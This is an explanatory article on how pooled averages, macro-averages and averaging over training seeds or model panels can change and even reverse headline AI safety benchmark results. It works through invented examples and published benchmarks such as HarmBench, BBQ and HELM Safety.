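# How averaging over benchmarks, models and training seeds changes headline AI safety results

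## How a headline safety number is built

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text (the prompt) and produce more text (the response). Developers train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud. To test this training, researchers send a model many such requests and count how often it complies. They usually report the result as a single percentage, or as two percentages to show a change. For example, they might report that unsafe responses fell from 12% to 3% after a change in training.

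A headline safety number is nearly always an average of averages. Researchers average over prompts, then over several collections of prompts, and often over several models or training runs as well. At each step, they can choose among several reasonable ways to average. Two of these methods, applied to the same responses, can give numbers that differ by a factor of three, and can reverse which of two models ranks as safer.

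### Benchmarks, judges and unsafe rates

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and a procedure for scoring the responses. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, has 1,993 prompts covering nine categories of risk, ten attack strategies (ways of disguising or pressing a request) and two languages. HarmBench, an older and widely used benchmark, has a standard text set of 400 "behaviors", which are harmful things a user might ask for.

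Reading thousands of responses by hand is slow, so most benchmarks use a judge, usually another language model, to label each response according to written instructions about what counts as harmful. The unsafe rate is the share of prompts for which the judge labels the model's response unsafe. When the prompts are jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into acting against its training, researchers mostly call this share the attack success rate.

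In symbols, let $y_i$ be 1 if the response to prompt $i$ is unsafe and 0 if it is not. With $n$ prompts the unsafe rate is

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i .$$

The formula doesn't specify how to judge whether a response is unsafe. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, judges the same data in two ways: whether the response is unsafe in its context, and whether the content is toxic in itself. It applies the formula to each set of judgments, so a model has two unsafe rates on the same benchmark.

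Researchers also choose which responses to include in the denominator. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of four models on Chinese safety questions, the unsafe rate excludes responses whose label remained in dispute, while the refusal rate includes them. The unsafe rates range from 11.06% for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to 28.43% for Kimi-K2.5. For *TRACE*, four models answered 1,993 prompts each, and the researchers kept 5,000 of the 7,972 possible responses after dropping those with a missing answer or reasoning trace. In that benchmark, 43% of the prompts are labeled "safe", so an unsafe rate over all responses is probably lower than one over responses to harmful requests alone.

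The headline number also depends on the judge. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had one judge model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) apply each version to the same HarmBench responses from six models. Depending on the wording, the measured rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3 but varied by only 2.1 points for GPT-4.1. The ranking of the six models was more stable than the rates. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, averaged 0.89 across pairs of wordings. Zhang had no human labels for comparison, so we don't know which wording is most accurate. Adding more test prompts wouldn't answer that question, because the same judge would score them with the same instructions.

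### Two kinds of seed

Chance enters a safety result at two different points, and researchers use the word "seed" for both.

Training starts from random initial weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) and goes through the data in a random order. The training seed is the number that fixes this randomness. Changing the seed produces a different model, even if the data and training recipe stay the same. A checkpoint is one saved, trained model with a specific model type, training recipe and training seed.

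Chance also affects a model's answers after training, because the model normally picks each next word by a weighted random draw. The sampling seed fixes those draws, so a new seed gives new answers from the same checkpoint. Researchers can remove most of this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely word. Zhang did this and collected one response per behavior.

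The difference between sampling seeds and training seeds matters whenever a paper reports a mean "over seeds". *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) reports HarmBench results for 100 prompts with three sampling seeds each, or 300 responses per model tested. The spread across those seeds measures how much one model's answers vary, but not how much the results would change if someone retrained the model.

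*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) instead uses five training seeds, each a separate training run, and tests the resulting models on the same prompts. The five models refused between 40.49% and 41.32% of the harmless prompts and between 84.73% and 85.19% of the toxic ones. This spread reflects variation from retraining, at least for that one recipe.

Those refusal rates also show that averaging scores is useful only if a higher score is better on all of them or worse on all of them. Each run covered 1,319 harmless and 655 toxic prompts, and the models refused about 55% of all prompts combined. That figure is hard to read as good or bad, because refusing a toxic request is presumably right and refusing a harmless one is a mistake.

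### From one response to a panel of models

Four levels of averaging lie between a single response and a typical headline: prompts, benchmarks, training seeds and models.

Take one checkpoint and $K$ benchmarks, where benchmark $k$ has $n_k$ prompts. Suppose the model answers each prompt $S$ times, with $S$ different sampling seeds. Its unsafe rate on benchmark $k$ is then

$$r_k = \frac{1}{n_k S}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\sum_{s=1}^{S} y_{k,i,s} .$$

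*The Tokens Strike Back* uses this formula, apart from a factor of 100 for percentages. If every prompt has the same number of valid responses, averaging over prompts first gives the same result as averaging over sampling seeds first. If the numbers differ, the paper divides by the total number of valid responses, so a prompt with three valid responses counts three times as much as a prompt with one. The same choice about weighting arises at every higher level of averaging, with larger effects.

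At the level of benchmarks there are two common rules. The pooled average puts all prompts from all benchmarks together and averages once, so that each prompt counts equally:

$$P = \frac{\sum_k n_k r_k}{\sum_k n_k} .$$

The macro-average takes the plain mean of the benchmark scores, so that each benchmark counts equally whatever its size (the Stanford leaderboard HELM Safety works this way):

$$M = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k r_k .$$

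$P$ and $M$ both belong to one checkpoint. A panel average goes further up. It is the mean of a result over a chosen set of models, usually after averaging over each model's training seeds. The name is not a standard one, though the practice is common enough. If there are $J$ models, model $j$ has $T_j$ training seeds, and $X_{j,t}$ is the result for seed $t$ of model $j$ (its pooled average, its macro-average, or its rate on a single benchmark), then

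$$\text{panel average} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(\frac{1}{T_j}\sum_{t=1}^{T_j} X_{j,t}\right).$$

Averaging each model's runs before averaging across models can give a different headline number from averaging all the runs together. Suppose a laboratory has trained the cheaper of two models five times, with an unsafe rate of 4% each time, and the other once, with a rate of 16%. Averaging within each model first gives 10%. The plain mean over all six checkpoints is 6%, because the cheaper model accounts for five of them. If every model has the same number of runs, the two methods give the same figure.

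Real results also pool across models, often without much notice. In *TRACE*, 45% of the 5,000 final responses left after filtering are unsafe. A model that lost fewer responses to missing text counts for more in that 45%.

### Where "micro" and "macro" come from

Many papers call the pooled average a micro-average. The terms "micro" and "macro" come from the testing of document search. *Evaluation*, the seventh chapter of C. J. van Rijsbergen's textbook *Information Retrieval* (second edition, 1979), describes two ways to sum up how well a search system did over many queries. Micro-evaluation adds up the documents over all queries, then computes precision (the share of retrieved documents that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant documents that the system found) from the totals. Macro-evaluation computes precision for each query at set levels of recall, then averages over queries.

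At one point in the chapter's worked data, one query retrieves 25 documents, 20 of them relevant, and another retrieves 40, 24 of them relevant. Pooling the documents gives a precision of 44 out of 65, or 0.68. Averaging the two queries' precisions, 0.8 and 0.6, gives 0.70. The choice between pooling and averaging hardly matters when the two queries are of similar size.

Lewis (1991), in *Evaluating Text Categorization I*, applied both microaveraging and macroaveraging to text categorization, the task of sorting documents into fixed topics, with topics taking the place of queries. He observed that search researchers favored macroaveraging, partly because it gives every query equal weight, whereas pooled recall gives more weight to users who wanted many documents. Researchers in categorization had mostly used microaveraging.

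Lewis did not think either habit was right in general. If a system files documents for later searching, and people search for each topic about as often as it occurs in the documents, microaveraging seemed very appropriate to him. If the system routes documents to a company's divisions, and every division is equally important, macroaveraging is more informative. He added that the choice "will often not be clearcut", and assumed microaveraging for the rest of his paper.

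The gap can be wide on real data. *Evaluation of text classification*, a section of the 2008 textbook *Introduction to Information Retrieval* by Manning, Raghavan and Schütze, compares classifiers on a collection of Reuters news stories with 90 topics of very uneven size. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall, and higher is better. On the micro-average, support vector machines score 89 and the k-nearest-neighbor method scores 86. Both score 60 on the macro-average, so the three-point lead disappears when every topic counts equally. Naive Bayes, a simpler method, scores 80 on the micro-average and 47 on the macro-average. The textbook advises reading the micro-average as a measure of performance on the large classes and computing the macro-average for a sense of the small ones. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, by Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), also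 warns that the most common classes can dominate a micro-average and mask weak performance on the rest.

Security and safety testing applies the same idea to whole datasets instead of topics within a dataset. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a company preprint, tests a detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in text a model will read) on 16 public benchmarks with 12,111 samples. It reports both averages and treats a large gap between them as a sign that the detector does much better on some benchmarks than on others.

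The algebra is simpler for unsafe rates than for precision or F1 because the denominator of an unsafe rate is the number of prompts, which the benchmark's builders fixed in advance. Unless a study throws out responses, the weights in $P$ are therefore the same for every model. The denominator of precision is the number of times the system answered "yes", so the weights in a pooled precision depend partly on the system's behavior.

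### The same responses, opposite rankings

Here is an invented example. Three benchmarks have 100, 400 and 2,000 prompts, and two models, A and B, answer every prompt once.

| | Small benchmark | Middle benchmark | Large benchmark | Pooled average | Macro-average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 | 400 | 2,000 | | |
| Model A, unsafe rate | 40% | 10% | 2% | 4.8% | 17.3% |
| Model B, unsafe rate | 10% | 10% | 8% | 8.4% | 9.3% |

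Model A gives 40 unsafe responses on each benchmark, for a total of 120 out of 2,500, or 4.8%. Model B gives 10, 40 and 160, for a total of 210 out of 2,500, or 8.4%. A is therefore safer by the pooled average. The macro-average, computed from the same responses, is 17.3% for A and 9.3% for B, which makes B the safer model.

The models tie on the middle benchmark, so it plays no part in the reversal. A trails by 30 points on the small benchmark and leads by 6 on the large one, so these differences cancel when the large benchmark has exactly five times the weight of the small one. Pooling gives it twenty times the weight, because it has twenty times the prompts, and A comes out ahead. Macro-averaging gives the two benchmarks equal weight, which puts A behind.

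The pooled ranking also depends on how many prompts the benchmark's builders chose to write, which has nothing to do with either model. If they had written 400 prompts for the small benchmark instead of 100, with the same unsafe rates, each model would have 240 unsafe responses out of 2,800, and the two would tie at 8.6%. The macro-averages would not change.

### Why the two averages differ

The difference between the two averages follows an exact rule. Write $\bar n$ for the mean benchmark size, and remember that $M$ is the mean of the rates. Divide the top and the bottom of the pooled average by the number of benchmarks:

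$$P = \frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k n_k r_k}{\bar n} .$$

The top is now the mean of the products of size and rate. The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their products minus the product of their means, so the top equals $\bar n M + \operatorname{cov}(n, r)$. Hence

$$P = M + \frac{\operatorname{cov}(n, r)}{\bar n} .$$

The pooled average minus the macro-average equals the covariance of benchmark size and unsafe rate divided by the mean benchmark size. The covariance here is calculated by dividing by $K$, not by $K-1$ as many statistics programs do by default. It is positive if larger benchmarks tend to have higher unsafe rates, and negative if they tend to have lower ones.

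For model A, the mean benchmark size is 2,500/3, or 833.3 prompts, and the mean rate is 17.33%. The small benchmark is 733.3 prompts below the mean size and 22.67 points above the mean rate. The middle one is 433.3 prompts and 7.33 points below the means, and the large one is 1,166.7 prompts above and 15.33 points below. Multiplying each pair of differences gives about −16,622, +3,178 and −17,889, and the mean of these products is the covariance, about −10,444. Dividing the covariance by the mean size gives −12.53 points, and adding that to the mean rate gives the pooled average, 4.8%.

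For model B, the same correction is only −0.93 points, because its rates hardly vary across benchmarks. Model A is 8 points worse than B on the macro-average, but pooling lowers A's score by 11.6 points more than B's, which reverses the ranking and puts A ahead by 3.6 points.

The two averages agree when benchmark size and unsafe rate are uncorrelated across the benchmarks. This is always true if every benchmark has the same number of prompts or the model has the same unsafe rate on all of them. Otherwise, a correlation of exactly zero would be a coincidence in a suite of only three or four benchmarks. Only the relative sizes of the benchmarks matter, so using ten times as many prompts in every benchmark would change neither average if the unsafe rates stayed the same.

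The same derivation applies to groups within a benchmark. HarmBench's 400 behaviors fall into seven categories, ranging from 22 behaviors on general harm to 100 on copyright, so its overall rate is a pooled average in which copyright has a quarter of the weight. Zhang found that copyright was also the category most sensitive to judge wording. Its measured rate varied by 39.6 points across the twelve wordings, compared with 5.4 points for misinformation, the next most sensitive category. At a quarter of the weight, that variation alone moves the overall rate by about ten points. If the seven categories had equal weight, it would move the rate by less than six.

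A reader therefore needs to know which rule produced a number, and the metric's name often doesn't show this. In *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, a catalogue of 195 AI safety benchmarks, Solanke (2026) found that familiar labels such as "safety score" regularly cover different judges and aggregation rules. Some of the catalogue's composites, which combine several scores into a single number, weight their parts equally, while others weight them by domain or by inverse difficulty. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial mainly for biomedical researchers, lists the aggregation rule among the things any report must state.

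The three averages measure different things, so none is a mistaken version of another. The pooled average is the probability of an unsafe response to a prompt drawn at random from all the benchmarks combined. The macro-average is the probability of an unsafe response when a benchmark is first picked at random, with equal chances, and a prompt is then drawn from it. The panel average is the expected result for a model picked at random from this particular set and trained with one of the seeds the researchers happened to use.

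## The case for pooling all prompts

Someone who runs a chatbot mostly wants to know how often it will give an unsafe answer in use. Suppose a share $q_k$ of the requests it receives are of the kind that benchmark $k$ tests, and the model fails on a fraction $r_k$ of those. The failure rate per request is then

$$R = \sum_k q_k r_k .$$

The pooled average is the same sum with $n_k/N$ in place of $q_k$, where $N$ is the total number of prompts. It therefore estimates $R$ if each benchmark's share of the prompts matches its share of the requests. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, distinguishes the target mix (here, the requests), which defines the quantity of interest, from the sampling mix (here, the prompts), which only determines where the data come from.

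A rate per request can be converted into an expected number of failures. In the invented example with models A and B, the pooled averages were 4.8% and 8.4%. If the prompts are representative, an operator who expects a million requests can expect about 48,000 unsafe responses from A and 84,000 from B. Using A's macro-average of 17.3% would overestimate its unsafe responses at 173,000, more than three times as many.

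The pooled average also doesn't depend on how the prompts are divided into benchmarks. Splitting A's large benchmark into two halves of 1,000 prompts, each with a 2% unsafe rate, would lower the macro-average from 17.3% to 13.5% without changing any response. The pooled average would stay at 4.8%.

Safety researchers already pool prompts. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), a study of how further training can damage or restore a model's safety, collected 1,900 unsafe questions from four benchmarks. The study removed questions that overlapped with its training data, had three judge models vote on each response, and reported one unsafe rate over the whole set.

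Some evidence suggests that representative prompts can predict behavior in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) simulated ChatGPT conversations and had a judge model label misbehavior in the responses. For each category of misbehavior, the researchers fitted the relationship between earlier GPT-5-series models' evaluation results and their actual rates in production, then used it to forecast the rate for GPT-5.4. They fixed the forecasts before looking at that model's production data, although their method included an update made after the model's release. The forecasts generally fell within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. In the categories where a "Challenging Prompts" baseline existed, they were also better than that baseline at predicting whether a misbehavior would become more or less common.

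A factor of two to five is too coarse to distinguish A's 4.8% from B's 8.4%. The researchers also needed production data from earlier models, which outside testers rarely have, and they made a separate forecast for each category. Their results support testing on representative requests, which is stricter than pooling whatever benchmarks are available.

### Precision on the running example

The second argument for pooling is precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's prompts as a random sample from a much larger supply of possible prompts. A single response scored 0 or 1 has variance $r_k(1-r_k)$, so the unsafe rate over $n_k$ independent prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{r_k(1-r_k)/n_k}$. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would take with unlimited data. For a weighted average of independent benchmarks,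 with fixed weights $w_k$ that add up to 1, Hait gives the standard formula for the variance, which here becomes

$$\operatorname{Var} = \sum_k w_k^2 \, \frac{r_k(1-r_k)}{n_k} .$$

The pooled average has $w_k = n_k/N$ and the macro-average has $w_k = 1/K$. For model A, in percentage points:

| | Small benchmark | Middle benchmark | Large benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
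| Unsafe rate | 40% | 10% | 2% |
| Standard error of the rate | 4.90 | 1.50 | 0.31 |
| Times pooled weight (0.04, 0.16, 0.80) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Times macro weight (one third each) | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The standard error of each average is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in its row. It is 0.40 points for the pooled average and 1.71 for the macro-average. The small benchmark has 4% of the prompts but contributes 91% of the macro-average's variance. The macro-average would need about 46,000 prompts, split across the benchmarks in the same proportions, to be as precise as the pooled average is with 2,500.

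Both figures assume that the prompts are independent, which they often aren't. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, tripled when he accounted for the grouping. A safety benchmark that disguises the same harmful request in several ways has similar groups. Repeated answers to one prompt are not independent either, so three answers to each of 100 prompts, as in *The Tokens Strike Back*, carry less information than one answer to each of 300.

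Even with independent prompts, the pooled average's greater precision doesn't settle which average to use. Model B's standard errors are 0.55 points for the pooled average and 1.14 for the macro-average. Model A is ahead by 3.6 points on the pooled average and behind by 8.0 points on the macro-average, with standard errors of about 0.7 and 2.1 for these differences. Both differences are well beyond chance, so collecting more data would make each more certain without resolving the disagreement between them.

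Much of the macro-average's imprecision also comes from the sizes of these benchmarks. If the same 2,500 prompts were spread evenly across them, the standard error for model A would be 0.68 points. The split that minimizes the standard error is called Neyman allocation, and Hait uses it as a reference point. If every prompt costs the same, it gives each benchmark prompts in proportion to its weight times the standard deviation of a single response. For model A that means 1,317, 807 and 376 prompts, and a standard error of 0.62 points. The efficiency argument for pooling is therefore strongest when the tester can't change how many prompts each benchmark has.

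Pooling saves more prompts when researchers check results as they arrive and stop once the comparison is clear. In a simplified case with $J$ equally weighted groups, Hait shows that if researchers also want a guaranteed interval for every group, and add those intervals up to get the overall one, the overall interval is at least $\sqrt{J}$ times as wide as one from the pooled data alone. With 16 benchmarks, it would be at least four times as wide, and the test would need on the order of 16 times as many prompts. Hait acknowledges that other ways of combining groups give narrower intervals, but a tester who needs only one overall comparison can avoid the problem by pooling.

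### The MÖVE benchmark

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tried size-based weights on real data in *MÖVE*, which compares 39 language models for use in German public administration and is not a safety benchmark. Its performance tests cover summarization, question answering and topic extraction. For each task, they average over several datasets with equal weights. They computed a 95% confidence interval for each model (a range of plausible values for its true score) by repeatedly resampling the items within each dataset. They then counted the models whose intervals overlapped that of the top-ranked model. This "top tier" had 16 models on question answering and 7 on topic extraction.

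Weighting each dataset by its number of items, rather than equally, narrowed the intervals by 56–68%. The top tier shrank from 16 models to 4 on question answering and from 7 to 1 on topic extraction. An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so equal weighting would need roughly five to ten times as much data to produce intervals this narrow.

The researchers still weighted every dataset equally. MÖVE combines public datasets with the team's own, which cover German public administration but are sometimes very small. One summarization dataset has 40 items, compared with more than 800 in the public ones. Weighting by size would have made the score mostly a measure of performance on the public data, which models may also have seen in training. The researchers hadn't checked whether any model had trained on the test items, so guarding against this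 was a precaution.

Some evidence supports the first reason. When the team ranked the models on public data alone, 16 of the 39 moved by at least five places on question answering. Part of that movement could be noise, and the researchers say their smallest datasets make it hard to tell noise from a real effect of the subject matter. Larger datasets of their own would give them both precision and relevance.

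All the models were tested on the same items, so comparing them item by item might also separate some of the 16 in the top tier, even with equal weights. Miller recommends such paired comparisons because two models often do poorly on the same questions, and subtracting their scores on each question removes that shared variation. By his formula, if two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be if the models were tested on separate questions.

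### What benchmark sizes represent

The main objection to pooling is that the number of prompts a benchmark has in a category seldom reflects how often people make such requests. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, but that is no reason to think a quarter of harmful requests concern copyright. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, has 6,880 questions on race and ethnicity and 864 on sexual orientation, so pooling them would give race and ethnicity about eight times the weight of sexual orientation.

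Prompts written by a language model resemble a record of real use even less. A model wrote the safety prompts in *SSP-Bench* (2026) one category of harm at a time, drawing on existing attack prompts and reports of real AI incidents. The researchers told it to keep requests short because real users, they reasoned, write concisely. This may make the wording more realistic, but the number of prompts in each category still depends on how many the researchers asked for.

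The mix of questions matters because models have different strengths. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), a study of general ability rather than safety, 29.5% of model pairs ranked in one order on science questions and the opposite order on questions about art and sports. A pooled ranking of those pairs can depend on how many questions of each kind the test includes.

Pooling can also hide how models perform on a small category of prompts. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) examines a leaderboard that ranks models by users' preferences between responses. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. Such tasks were a small part of the data, so these results barely affected the overall ranking. A defender of pooling can reply that a rare task should have little influence on an average per request. This is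 a fair reply if the leaderboard's users ask for the same things as the people who will use the model, but it is weak for a company that wants a model to process data.

An operator with usage logs can do better than pooling or equal weights by estimating the shares $q_k$ from the logs and using them to weight the benchmark rates. The result is still a rate per request, but it doesn't assume that benchmark sizes reflect usage. It is less precise if a common kind of request has few test prompts. Each benchmark must also represent its own kind of request, because reweighting can't correct for unrealistic prompts within a benchmark.

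### Simpson's paradox

Pooling can mislead in another way if two models answer different mixes of prompts. A developer may skip a benchmark, or researchers may discard invalid outputs when one model produces more of them on some kinds of prompt. Here is an invented case with two models, X and Y:

| | Plain prompts | Jailbreaks | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, unsafe | 18 of 900 (2%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 58 of 1,000 (5.8%) |
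| Model Y, unsafe | 2 of 200 (1%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 242 of 1,000 (24.2%) |

Y is safer than X on both plain prompts and jailbreaks. X's pooled rate is about a quarter of Y's only because 80% of Y's prompts were jailbreaks, compared with 10% of X's.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Paradox* (Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay, 2021) defines it as a case where both subgroups clearly favor the same option, but the combined data favor the other one or neither. It cites an analysis of Covid-19 data in which Italy had a higher overall fatality rate than China but a lower rate in every age group.

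They also prove that the paradox can occur only if the two options differ in the size of at least one subgroup. Scoring both models on the same prompts therefore rules it out. The earlier reversal between A and B came instead from changing only the weights, since both models answered identical prompts.

If new tests aren't possible, researchers can reweight both models to a common mix. With 90% plain prompts and 10% jailbreaks, X's unsafe rate is 5.8% and Y's is 3.9%. With 20% plain prompts and 80% jailbreaks, the rates are 32.4% and 24.2%. Y has the lower unsafe rate under any common mix because its rate is lower on both types of prompt.

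Reweighting reduces precision somewhat. At the 90/10 mix, Y's lead of 1.9 points has a standard error of about 0.9, partly because its rate on plain prompts is based on only two failures. And if one model has no results on a benchmark, there is no rate to reweight. Researchers can then either compare the models only on shared benchmarks or estimate the missing rate with a statistical method such as partial pooling.

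### Bias spillover: a reversal or a masked effect?

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) invoke Simpson's paradox when discussing their own results on social bias in language models. They tested whether training a model to be less biased about gender makes it more biased about something else, which they call bias spillover. They trained three models on 3,847 gender questions from BBQ using direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to prefer one of two answers. They then compared each model's accuracy, before and after training, on held-out gender questions and on BBQ's other categories.

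Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous: the text doesn't contain the answer, and the correct choice is always something like "unknown". The other half supply enough information to identify the right person. Over both halves together, accuracy rose in every category for all three models, by an average of 14.52 points for Mistral 7B, 7.56 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.69 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The results for physical appearance look very different once the halves are separate:

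| Change in accuracy, physical appearance (points) | Ambiguous half | Half with enough information | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11.02 | +25.13 | +6.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.34 | +20.25 | +2.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.41 | +8.75 | +3.18 |

All three declines were statistically significant (p < 0.001). On ambiguous questions Llama also lost 5.63 points for sexual orientation and 3.98 for disability.

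Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay's definition of the paradox requires accuracy to move in the same direction in both halves and the overall figure to contradict them. These results don't fit that definition, because the halves moved in opposite directions and the overall change is close to their plain average. For Llama, −14.34 and +20.25 average to +2.96, and the reported overall change is +2.98. The overall figure still hides a real decline on ambiguous questions, but it's unclear how much of that decline is bias. Lower accuracy on these questions means that the model named a person more often when it should have answered "unknown", and accuracy doesn't show whether those answers matched the stereotype.

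Mistral's reported accuracy covers only valid answers, which slightly shifts the mix of questions being scored. Before training, Mistral gave valid answers to 757 of the 788 ambiguous questions on physical appearance and 714 of the 788 others. Weighting the two halves equally would raise its overall gain from 6.45 points to 7.05. Counting invalid answers as wrong would have a larger effect, raising the gain to about 11 points.

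Scoring the models on the same questions prevents Simpson's paradox, but it can't reveal a masked effect like this one. Macro-averaging over the two halves doesn't help either, because they are the same size and the macro-average is nearly equal to the pooled average. Only separate results for each half show the decline. The sign of the overall change also depends on BBQ's even split. For Llama, it would turn negative if ambiguous questions made up more than about 59% of the total.

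## The case for giving every benchmark equal weight

A rate per request counts every unsafe response the same, whether the model has insulted someone or explained how to build a bomb. Let $s_k$ be the average harm that one unsafe response of the kind in benchmark $k$ does. The expected harm per request is then

$$H = \sum_k q_k s_k r_k .$$

Pooling leaves out $s_k$ even when the benchmark sizes match the request shares $q_k$. The macro-average is proportional to $H$ if the product $q_k s_k$ is the same for every benchmark, which happens when answering rarer requests does proportionally more harm. If people ask for help with a weapon a thousand times less often than they ask for a slur, and helping with the weapon does a thousand times as much harm, the two benchmarks should get the same weight.

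A tester rarely knows either factor, and equal weights then have a modest formal advantage. Suppose only one benchmark matters, and the model fails every prompt on it and none on the others. The correct failure rate is 100%, but the average equals the weight the tester gave that benchmark. The error is therefore largest when that benchmark has the smallest weight, and equal weights make the smallest weight as large as possible. This guarantee is weak, because with five benchmarks the average can still be off by 80 points.

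### HELM Safety

*HELM Safety*, which a Stanford research center released in 2024, is the best-known example of this design. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues chose five benchmarks for it: BBQ, HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and XSTest. SimpleSafetyTests contains blunt requests about self-harm, physical harm and child sexual abuse. AnthropicRedTeam consists of attacks by people trying to make a model misbehave. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Each benchmark gets a score from 0 to 1, where higher is safer, and the headline score is the plain mean of the five.

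The published sizes show what pooling would do to this suite. HELM doesn't run every published prompt, however. The response records in Stanford AIMS Lab's *BBQ*, *Anthropic Red Team*, *XSTest*, *HarmBench* and *SimpleSafetyTests* give the number of prompts in the leaderboard's version 1.17.0:

| | Published prompts | Weight if pooled | Prompts run | Weight if pooled | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
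| BBQ | 58,492 | 59.5% | 999 | 33.9% | 20% |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 38,961 | 39.6% | 995 | 33.8% | 20% |
| XSTest | 450 | 0.5% | 450 | 15.3% | 20% |
| HarmBench | 321 | 0.3% | 400 | 13.6% | 20% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 0.1% | 100 | 3.4% | 20% |

At the published sizes, BBQ and AnthropicRedTeam would together have 99% of the weight in a pooled average. A model that complied with all 100 requests in SimpleSafetyTests would lose a tenth of a point on the pooled average and 20 points on the macro-average. BBQ is 585 times as large as SimpleSafetyTests because it fills templates with every combination of social groups, not because bias is that much more important than the harms SimpleSafetyTests covers, such as child sexual abuse.

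HELM probably draws a sample from each of the big benchmarks, since two of the counts are just under 1,000. This is a sensible way to save money, and it doesn't change what the macro-average estimates, because a random sample of 1,000 BBQ questions has the same expected score as the full set. But it would change what a pooled average estimates, since SimpleSafetyTests would go from 0.1% of the weight to 3.4% only because the testers used fewer BBQ questions.

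HELM Safety began with 24 models, and the AIMS Lab's records cover 81. HELM Safety won't grow much further, because, according to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the project since June 1, 2026, and will add no new evaluations to its leaderboards.

### Three models under both averages

The scores of six models from 2025 appear in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), which takes them from version 1.16.0. Here are three of the six, with the macro-average and two pooled averages computed from their rounded scores:

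| | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| BBQ | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| XSTest | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Macro-average | 0.906 | 0.866 | 0.838 |
| Pooled, prompts run | 0.918 | 0.896 | 0.877 |
| Pooled, published sizes | 0.949 | 0.964 | 0.946 |

Llama 4 Maverick is four points ahead of DeepSeek R1 on the macro-average. Weighting benchmarks by their published sizes puts it 1.5 points behind, because R1's four-point lead on BBQ then counts for far more than its 19-point deficit on HarmBench. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also swap the top two places, but the gap is less than a point, which rounding in the scores could explain. Weighting by the number of prompts HELM actually runs leaves all six models in their macro-average order.

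These figures also weaken the argument from precision. For model A in the running example, the macro-average had more than four times the standard error of the pooled average. For Llama 4 Maverick, if prompts are independent, the standard error is at most about 0.57 points for the macro-average and 0.47 for the pooled average over the prompts run. Equal weights make the standard error much larger when one benchmark is tiny and the model often fails on it. SimpleSafetyTests is small, but nearly every response to it is safe, so it adds little noise.

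### Averaging by category first

Giving every benchmark equal weight can give some kinds of harm more weight than others. Kaiyom and colleagues list six risk categories, and violence appears in four of their five benchmarks, discrimination in three, and fraud in two. A tester who wants to weight harms equally can sort the prompts by category, average within each category, and then average the categories.

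*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) keeps large groups from dominating its results by computing the unsafe rate for each subcategory of harmful output and then taking a macro-average across the categories. The benchmark has 6,802 prompts for models that handle both text and images, covering seven tasks, such as editing a picture or answering a question about one. It sorts harmful text outputs into nine categories with 21 subcategories, and harmful image outputs into seven categories with 15 subcategories.

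If each category's figure is the plain mean of its subcategories, a prompt in subcategory $s$ of category $c$ has the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{C \, S_c \, n_{c,s}},$$

where $C$ is the number of categories, $S_c$ the number of subcategories in category $c$, and $n_{c,s}$ the number of prompts in the subcategory. With nine categories, each has 11.1% of the total. A subcategory that makes up a whole category keeps all of that, while one of three in a category gets 3.7%. Averaging the 21 subcategories directly would give each of them 4.8%, and a category would gain weight whenever somebody divided it more finely.

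### The list of benchmarks sets the weights

That last problem affects every macro-average. Splitting the running example's largest benchmark in two has already lowered model A's macro-average. Suppose the benchmark's builders instead publish it as eight separate benchmarks of 250 prompts, one per topic, and each model's rate is the same on all eight (2% for A and 8% for B). There are now ten benchmarks, and the macro-averages are

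$$M_A = \frac{40 + 10 + 8 \times 2}{10} = 6.6\%, \qquad M_B = \frac{10 + 10 + 8 \times 8}{10} = 8.4\%.$$

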